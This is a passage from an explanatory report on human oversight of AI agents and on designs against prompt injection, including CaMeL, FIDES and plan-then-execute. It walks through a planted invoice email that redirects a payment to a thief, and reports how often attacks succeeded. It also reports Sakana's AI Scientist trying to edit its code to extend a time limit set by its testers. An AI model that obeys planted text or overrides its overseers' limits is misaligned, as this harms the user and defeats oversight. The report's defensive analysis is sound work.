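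Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious. With the plainest prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command in a session. The two studies differ in many other ways, but people probably do worse when dangerous requests are rare, as they are in normal work.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 200 of the plainest prompts would take 54 minutes and 200 of the fullest would take 111. Using the fuller prompts is practical only if a company asks for approval much less often.

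For the paper supplier's invoice, a prompt that reads "Allow the assistant to pay this invoice?" is nearly useless. A better one would show the amount and the full account number, and add that all earlier payments went to a different account. The software should take these facts from the payment request and the company's records, because an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction can't be trusted to describe its own action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. Here, that could mean warning that the bank can't recall the payment once it has gone. These details don't prove that the new account is false, but they give the employee a reason to phone the supplier.

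### Questions about the whole plan

An agent can ask the user to approve its plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests they think more about plans, even if many of the rejections have nothing to do with safety.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent that operates websites, in a study with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how involved the person stayed. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a decision was needed.

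Approving a plan therefore seems to prevent some trouble but doesn't replace an approval prompt at the critical step. As with PlanGuard, a plan to pay this morning's invoices wouldn't include the supplier's new account number, so the employee still has to see that number just before the payment goes out.

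## Can people review an agent's work on a long or complex task?

An approval prompt covers one action, but an employee often receives a whole piece of finished work. Suppose the office assistant has matched the quarter's 300 invoices to orders, updated supplier records and prepared a batch of payments for an employee to release. The paper supplier's new account number is on one line of that batch, and the line looks like all the others.

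The employee can judge a single payment from the amount, the account and the reason, but to judge the batch they have to work out how the assistant understood the task, follow what it did, and notice what it left out. If the assistant never applied a credit note, for example, nothing on the screen shows the omission.

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong while the result still looks fine. One of the paper's examples is the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. Its testers had limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. Someone who read only the final results would have had no reason to suspect this.

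Passi and Singh conclude that a reviewer needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in early enough to help. Being able to pause the agent is of little use if the reviewer can't tell when to do it.

### Results that are easy or hard to check

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Making a timetable without clashes may take hours, but anyone can check it for clashes in minutes. Others take nearly as much work to check as to produce. If an assistant reads 200 contracts and reports that none contains a penalty clause, the only sure way to check is to read all the contracts.

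*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, the first of which included tasks of both kinds. In that study, twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, and could correct it as it worked.

| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
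| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

People can check the pizza order by glancing at the cart, but to check that a list contains *all* the tuna appetisers, they have to search the site again. The tasks also differed in how hard they were for the agent, so the table doesn't measure ease of checking alone. But people clearly let errors through. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The one failure with the pizza also came from a participant trusting the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were two.

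The invoice batch involves both kinds of checking. An employee can easily confirm that the payments add up to the total, and software can compare each account number with a list of confirmed ones. It is much harder to establish whether the goods on every invoice arrived.

### Hidden defects in finished code

The most detailed measurements of this kind of review come from programming, where researchers can establish whether a result is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 36 people who knew at least basic Python and worked with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, a self-contained piece of a program, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of supplied tests. They were warned that these tests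 covered only basic functionality.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced:

- **No defect:** the code was correct and passed the tests.
- **Hidden defect:** the code broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, but still passed the tests.
- **Visible failure:** the code was wrong, the tests failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Each participant did two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind per round. That gave 71 usable cases with a hidden defect, and participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a company can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs a second look.

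In one task, finding the defect depended on choosing the right check. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but wouldn't reveal it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this defect in 75% of cases, the highest rate for any task, compared with 8% for the lowest.

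Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. Few of the misses therefore came from not checking at all. Far more often, the check was too general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, the participant's own evidence showed the defect, but they didn't realise what it meant.

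#### Time and attention

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so these figures don't prove that slower reviewers catch more. At 10.8 minutes per function, a person could review about 44 functions in an eight-hour day without breaks. A coding agent can write that many in far less time.

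The successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43% for the others. They may have been reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could easily rate the less successful ones as more diligent.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This would be worrying if it held generally, since a reliable agent produces long runs of correct work. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. If the extra care had just worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate for hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round, not to 9%. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

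The researchers planted all the defects, which were errors rather than attacks. An attacker has a reason to make the result look normal, which could make an attack harder to notice than these errors. But an attack may also leave something conspicuous, such as a payment nobody ordered. The 39% is therefore only a rough guide to how often reviewers would notice the effects of a prompt injection.

### Better displays of what the agent did

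Agents usually leave a record of their plan, actions and explanations, often with screenshots. Participants in Microsoft's first study found this record long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter versions with twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to the evidence, and the third was a checklist of requirements for the answer, with a list of the agent's assumptions.

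Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers as wrong in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each version came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and it usually did. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that one of them failed.

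In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

With the new display, the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds overall, and from 271 to 230 seconds when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of only two judgements (35 of 48 correct compared with 37). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more of the correct answers.

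Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The green ticks on the checklist may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. A real product that worked this way would repeat whatever a hijacked agent reported, in a more convincing form.

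### How developers review in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do, writing standing instructions and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

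The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. The agent produced a lot of code, which they found harder to follow than their own. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Corrections added to the work, because an agent asked to fix one fault may also change other parts of the program, and a careful developer then has to review everything again.

Most of them had found ways to do less:

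- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent most where they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

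Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for ordinary work, where a developer who checked everything would gain little from using an agent. The shortcuts are much weaker against prompt injection. An agent that has obeyed planted text has departed from its plan, so reading the plan won't reveal the injection. Tests can miss it too, because they normally check that a program does what it should and seldom check whether it does anything else.

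One developer, though, read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code behaved. Others reviewed established products more strictly than prototypes. The interviews can't show how common each habit is. They took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much weaker than today's, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

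### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewers get worse at the job the longer they do it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, and apply its reasoning to agents. When a machine does the routine work, its operators lose skill from lack of practice and lose track of the situation, but they must still take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

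Superficial review may also reinforce itself through training, because developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next review even more superficial.

Some evidence supports the premise that review takes skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the trend is what one would expect.

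The evidence that supervision itself erodes the skill is much weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported or comes from other uses of AI. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. But writing an essay with help differs from supervising an agent, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill. Supporting the claim would require a study that tracks, over months, whether people who supervise agents come to catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe one.

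Dissanayake and colleagues' results are a weak test, but they don't suggest that using agents erodes skill. Participants who often used agents did about as well as those who rarely did, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. After seeing their results from the first round, participants resolved 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, but they didn't check more often. Some of this improvement may have come from ordinary practice with the tasks, but it suggests that supervising agents can build skill if people learn what they missed, which nobody tells them in most jobs.

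One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose could provide this feedback. An organisation plants known errors in an agent's output and records whether the reviewer finds them. Reviewers who miss too many take a break, change tasks or get more training. Their other proposals include regular practice without AI and having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against the reviewers.

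They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The improvement between rounds suggests that they can, at least when someone shows them their mistakes.

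### Ways to reduce the work

**Automated tests** are the most obvious help. Someone writes a test once and a computer can repeat it after every change, so people have much less work to do when reviewing corrected code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that good enough tests would remove the need to read the agent's code, but a person would still have to make sure the tests covered everything that mattered. In the Python experiment, every hidden defect passed the supplied tests. If the agent writes the tests too, they may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as its code.

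**Splitting the work** into small pieces makes each one easier to understand and test, and leaves the agent fewer decisions to make on its own. Several of the developers did this. The company could have the office assistant handle changes to supplier records separately from payments, so that an employee reviews a list of three changed accounts instead of searching for them among 300 invoices. But more pieces can mean more approvals and more approval fatigue. Someone also still has to consider how the pieces fit together, because steps that are harmless separately can do damage together, as with the deleted backups and the rebuilt database.

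**Sampling** gives a reviewer enough time for each item by leaving most items unreviewed. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 functions a week, 20 of them with a hidden defect, and a reviewer spends one day a week checking 44 chosen at random. Each sample will contain about 0.9 defects on average. At the 39% detection rate from the experiment, the reviewer will find roughly one defect every three weeks.

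The reviewer's count therefore understates the agent's errors. Planting errors in the sample can help the company correct for this and get a reasonable estimate of the agent's error rate. If the reviewer finds four out of ten planted errors, the sample probably contains about two and a half times as many real errors as they report, provided the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

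**AI help for reviewers** could in principle combine the strengths of humans and AI. Researchers tested this in 2026 on 1,886 items involving factual knowledge, reasoning over long documents and detecting deception. Combining human and AI judgements gave the right answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

Choosing between the human and AI answers could add little accuracy because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The researchers' rule used the model's confidence, which was a poor guide because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

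The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions. They seldom caught its mistakes, as a human reviewer needs to do.

These were questions with known answers, and the people and the AI worked from much the same material. The employee who releases the invoice batch can help by phoning the paper supplier, but probably won't read 300 lines better than a reviewing model would. Software should therefore flag the changed account number so that the employee has time to make the call.

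### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight as one safeguard for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must enable the people who oversee such a system to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises.

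Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. The participants in the Python experiment could inspect, change and reject everything the agent wrote, and the instructions had warned them about the limits of the tests. They still missed 61% of the hidden defects. A company could plausibly give its reviewers everything on the list and get similar results.

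Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it, the National Law Review reports. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out by then.

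Many agents will remain outside these rules even after those dates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but says an agent that writes code generally isn't. An agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The recruiter's system in David C's example, which a hidden line in a CV could manipulate, would need human oversight under Article 14 from December 2027, but the office assistant that pays the paper supplier probably would not.

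## Can a system be built so that planted text cannot choose the action?

Filters, reviewing models and human reviewers all have to notice that something is wrong, and each sometimes fails. Another approach is to assume that the model will sooner or later obey planted text, and to use ordinary program code to limit what can happen next. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way, without having to recognise an attack.

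A language model can't separate commands from data internally, so developers have to enforce the separation in the system around it. Published designs differ mainly in how much they still let the agent do.

### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an old security principle, each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. David C advises developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to an agent's tools, since a successful injection could cause the same harm. An assistant that only summarises mail should therefore have no payment tool.

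The office assistant does need to pay invoices, so its permissions have to depend on what it is reading. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The paper supplier can email the company but can't make payments from the company's account or edit the company's records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while the supplier's email is in its context.

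In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to whole systems. They require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The simplest way to stop planted text from choosing the action is never to show the agent the results of its actions. A customer service agent, for example, might only pick an action from a short list in response to each request, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. Text planted in the order can't influence the agent because the agent never reads it. But such an agent couldn't answer a question about what an invoice says, so most designs allow the system to read untrusted text and try to prevent that text from influencing the choice of action.

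### A plan fixed in advance

In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and software then allows only those calls. (PlanGuard also compares calls with a plan, but it lets another model excuse the differences.)

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan is to read today's calendar and then email John Doe. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both. It can still change the text of the email, which comes from the calendar.

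Suppose the user tells the office assistant, "Pay the invoices that came in this morning." The assistant plans to read the morning's emails, take the amount and account number from each invoice, and pay. The plan contains no change to the supplier records, so the planted instruction to replace the bank details on file fails even if the model would have obeyed it. But the money still goes to the thief, because the plan takes the account number for the payment from the email.

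### Separate models for planning and reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A reading model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them.

Suppose the user wants to email an address that appears in a document. The planning model uses the reading model to find it. The software stores the answer under a name such as VAR1 and gives the planning model only that name. The planning model writes a call that sends an email to VAR1, and the software inserts the real address when it runs the call. The planning model never receives the answer, so an instruction hidden in the answer can't affect the plan.

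A narrower version restricts what the reading model may answer. For example, a system collecting this month's invoices from a folder can have a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no. A malicious file can then do no more than be wrongly counted as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could achieve the same by putting a false invoice in the folder.

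Neither version controls which values end up in an approved call. If the reading model returns the thief's account number, the planning model will use it without seeing it. To prevent this, the system also has to track where each value came from.

### CaMeL: tracking the source of each value

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL in 2025 that does this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

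1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program in the language Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program.
3. Where the program has to make sense of some text, it calls a reading model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy, which is a set of fixed rules.

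For the paper supplier's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = read_email(sender="paper supplier", date="today")
invoice = reading_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter records that the account number came from an email. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the company's confirmed supplier records, the interpreter blocks the last line, even though it is part of the plan. A program that took the account number from the records and only the amount from the email would pass the check, and the money would go to the real supplier.

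The outcome depends on that rule, and someone has to write it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent may transfer money only to a verified contact. The company also needs a rule about amounts, because the email could inflate the invoice. Overpaying the real supplier is a much smaller problem than paying a thief, and comparing the amount with the purchase order would catch most overpayments.

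The supplier records need protection too. If the assistant can copy an account number from an email into the records, and the records don't show its source, a payment to that account weeks later will look safe. False bank details could then get past an otherwise sensible rule.

#### What CaMeL costs

The original tests used AgentDojo. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

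Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion in October 2026, when they tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that one agent distributes among four specialised agents. Averaged over five models, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable performance. They ran CaMeL without any rules about individual values, so these losses come from the fixed program alone. A real policy would probably also block some legitimate calls.

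The same study showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a group of agents, because untrusted text can reach one agent as part of the instructions it receives from another. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. The rate fell to zero when software also kept instructions and data separate in the messages between agents. This extra separation lowered task completion by only about 3 points on average in the test with professional tasks.

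However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark even without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. A fixed set of attacks can't show much benefit from adding CaMeL to models that already resist nearly all of them. The argument for using CaMeL with these models is that it makes some outcomes impossible, even under attacks nobody has tried yet.

### FIDES: labels for trust and confidentiality

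CaMeL's planning model has to write its whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the agent chooses each step after the previous one. FIDES attaches two labels to the data the agent handles. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels:

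- The result is trusted only if everything that went into it is trusted.
- If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two basic rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to the decision. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop planted text from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal.

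If the agent read an untrusted email directly, every later decision would count as untrusted, and the agent could not take any consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides the email behind a variable name, much as Willison proposed. When the agent needs information from the email, it can query a reading model and restrict the form of the answer.

For example, a user might ask the agent to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The reading model answers yes or no. A policy can allow the agent to act on that answer, because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. The attacker may still change the answer, and the date and participants come from the email, so a false meeting could end up in the calendar.

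A policy can also set different rules for different parts of a tool call. For a message, it can require a trusted recipient but allow the body to include text from the web. For the supplier's invoice, it could require a trusted account number but let the invoice reference come from the email.

#### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, now an old model. They compared it with an ordinary agent, with and without rule enforcement. The completion rates below come from runs without attacks and give equal weight to AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and chat tasks.

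| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped every attack on both FIDES and the ordinary agent, so the advantage of FIDES is that it can do more work under them. Costa and colleagues put this advantage at 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with the reasoning model o1. FIDES with GPT-4o still completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent without rules.

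The completion rate fell most on banking tasks, from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are designed to block. Other failures came from the model's mistakes in handling variables, and stronger models make fewer of these. For example, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

The absence of successful attacks also depended on ideal labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company cannot label its data this way because it does not know which fields future attacks will use.

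A planner can recover some of the lost work without relaxing the rules by taking them into account when it chooses its steps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents such a planner, Prudentia, and reports that it completed more tasks and relied less on human approval than earlier designs that enforced the same rules.

### What "secure" means for such a system

A fixed plan guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action, but the text can still influence which planned actions the agent takes. For example, if the plan is to pay overdue invoices today and the rest next week, an email can make its own invoice look overdue.

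Leaks are harder to define, because a useful assistant often has to share private information. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers an assistant that answers meeting requests by sending the calendar of its user, Alice. A definition that prohibited revealing any private information to outsiders would reject this assistant, even though it does what Alice wants. Calling the assistant insecure whenever it obeys planted text would also be too strict, because someone whose email orders it to send the calendar learns only what an honest meeting request would have revealed.

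Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and rules, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

More exactly, the test considers any two possible values of the user's private data, such as two different calendars. If planted text lets an attacker learn from the real agent which value is correct, some input must also make the reference agent reveal the difference. Alice's assistant passes this test for an injection that asks for her calendar. It fails if planted text makes it send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

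Dongol proves that an agent has relative security if, when it first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could make it call. If the tools are withdrawn later, planted text could trigger a call before then. The measure is a strict version of the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it reads.

The proof, which the proof checker Isabelle verified, makes some assumptions:

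- Each injection leads to a single tool call.
- The moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the private data.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

The same analysis supports tying each approval to an exact action. If Alice approves one particular reply, planted text can't change what is sent under that approval, as it could if she had approved only the next use of the email tool.

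An agent that refuses every tool call is also relatively secure, so developers have to check separately whether a secure agent still does its job. For example, Dongol's model of an agent with CaMeL-style records leaks nothing to an attacker who can't see refused calls, but it also refuses to send the honest reply that the user wanted.

Relative security covers only leaks of private data. An assistant could meet the definition and still send the paper supplier's payment to a thief's account, because doing so needn't leak any.

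### What the rules don't cover

**Wrong labels and policies** undermine any guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these designs normally treat whatever the user writes as trusted, although the user may have copied it from elsewhere. Suppose an employee believes the supplier's email and pastes the new account number into a request to pay. A policy that accepts any trusted account number would allow the payment, while one that accepts only numbers from the confirmed supplier records would stop it. Missing labels are also a risk, because the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

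**Manipulated content** can pass through an action that the rules allow. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make FIDES's reading model produce an empty summary. CaMeL's guarantee explicitly excludes such cases. The office assistant would also break no rule if its false summary led an employee to pay the thief by hand.

**Tasks that depend on what the agent reads** are the most serious limitation. In AgentDojo, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill, and the agent can plan in advance to read the bill and send the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan along the way. Much ordinary work does require one. For example, a shop's checkout page may ask the customer to log in first, and an agent that ignores every instruction it reads can't finish the purchase.

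Li and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and follow some helpful instructions from outside. Defences that rely on the initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness on this benchmark.

Both benchmarks are probably unrepresentative. AgentDojo contains almost no tasks that need replanning, which makes fixed plans look better than they are, while every task in AgentDyn needs it. Before choosing a design, a company would benefit from counting how many of its own assistant's tasks could have been planned in advance.

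**Attackers who adapt to the rules** are another uncertainty. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier tests of twelve defences built into models or placed on their inputs. These defences looked strong against fixed attacks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. Fixed rules should be harder to defeat than classifiers, but few researchers have tested rule-based designs as thoroughly.

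In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as the agent and write the rules, and took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups.

| Tasks | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
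|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6% of cases, no more often than the standard one. But Narisetty and colleagues tried only one such attack, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. The agent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

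Progent's effect on how much work the agent completed varied greatly with the type of task. In the office tasks, it halved the amount of completed work and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded there even without it. In the banking tasks, it cut successful attacks by nine tenths, and the agent completed as much work as before.

### Are fixed rules worth their cost?

Supporters regard such limits as the only dependable basis for high-stakes use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they prefer to build agents that can do less. Costa and colleagues argue that critical uses in business, banking and medicine need guarantees that don't depend on probability. David C likewise prioritises safeguards outside the model over attempts to keep malicious text from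 reaching it.

Their argument holds even if models become hard to trick. An agent that resists 99.9% of attacks will still eventually make a bad payment if enough attackers try, and nobody can predict which attempt will work. A rule that limits payments to confirmed accounts will block payments to any other account no matter how many attacks there are, provided that the rule and the records it relies on are correct.

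Critics reply that people use agents for tasks they can't specify in advance. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all the defences they tested are too weak or too restrictive for real use. Wang and colleagues add that existing benchmarks favour restrictive defences because few of their tasks require the agent to act on what it finds.

Xiang and colleagues accept much of both arguments. Even a missing software component can make a fixed plan fail, and a developer who asks an agent to find a fault can't list in advance every file the agent will need. They therefore want agents to be able to change their plans and even their policies. A model would have to judge some of these changes, but it should receive only a narrow, structured description of each one, never raw text from outside. Fixed limits would still serve as the system's "skeleton and backbone".

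*Trident* (November 2026) shows how this might work. Its planning model receives information from untrusted text only as answers and feedback with a limited range of possible values, and a budget caps the total amount. The paper reports that the system completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model, on a new benchmark in which the right plan depends on what the agent reads. On average, this was better than any other defence in the comparison. With a person involved in the decisions, none of the tested attacks succeeded. However, leaving 26% to 46% of tasks incomplete is a considerable loss, and relying on a person brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

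The disagreement is partly about different kinds of work. A coding agent that explores an unfamiliar project needs to change its plans constantly, and its user can reverse most of its edits. Strict rules on every step would seriously hinder the agent and prevent little lasting harm. Payments are more predictable and much harder to undo. Suppliers seldom change banks, so requiring account numbers to come from confirmed records would block few legitimate invoices.

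The company can therefore let the office assistant search, summarise and draft fairly freely, while applying strict rules to payments, changes to supplier records and messages to outsiders. If the paper supplier really has changed banks, the rule will block a legitimate payment until an employee has phoned the supplier and updated the record, so the supplier may be paid a day late.

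## Can actions be delayed, rehearsed or made undoable?

While the supplier waits that extra day, the company can still cancel the payment. Developers can build similar delays into many of an agent's actions. They can also have the agent rehearse an action or work on a copy, so an otherwise irreversible action stays reversible for a while.

| Technique | What it protects | How long the window lasts | Who must check |
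|---|---|---|---|
| Draft instead of a sent message | The recipient, and any data in the message | Until someone sends it | The user |
| Holding period for a payment | The money | A fixed time, such as a day | An employee, the payee or a program |
| Soft deletion, which hides data before erasing it | The deleted data | A fixed time, such as the 48 hours in Railway's dashboard | Whoever would miss the data |
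| Snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state | The saved files or records | Until the snapshot expires or someone deletes it | Whoever would notice the damage |
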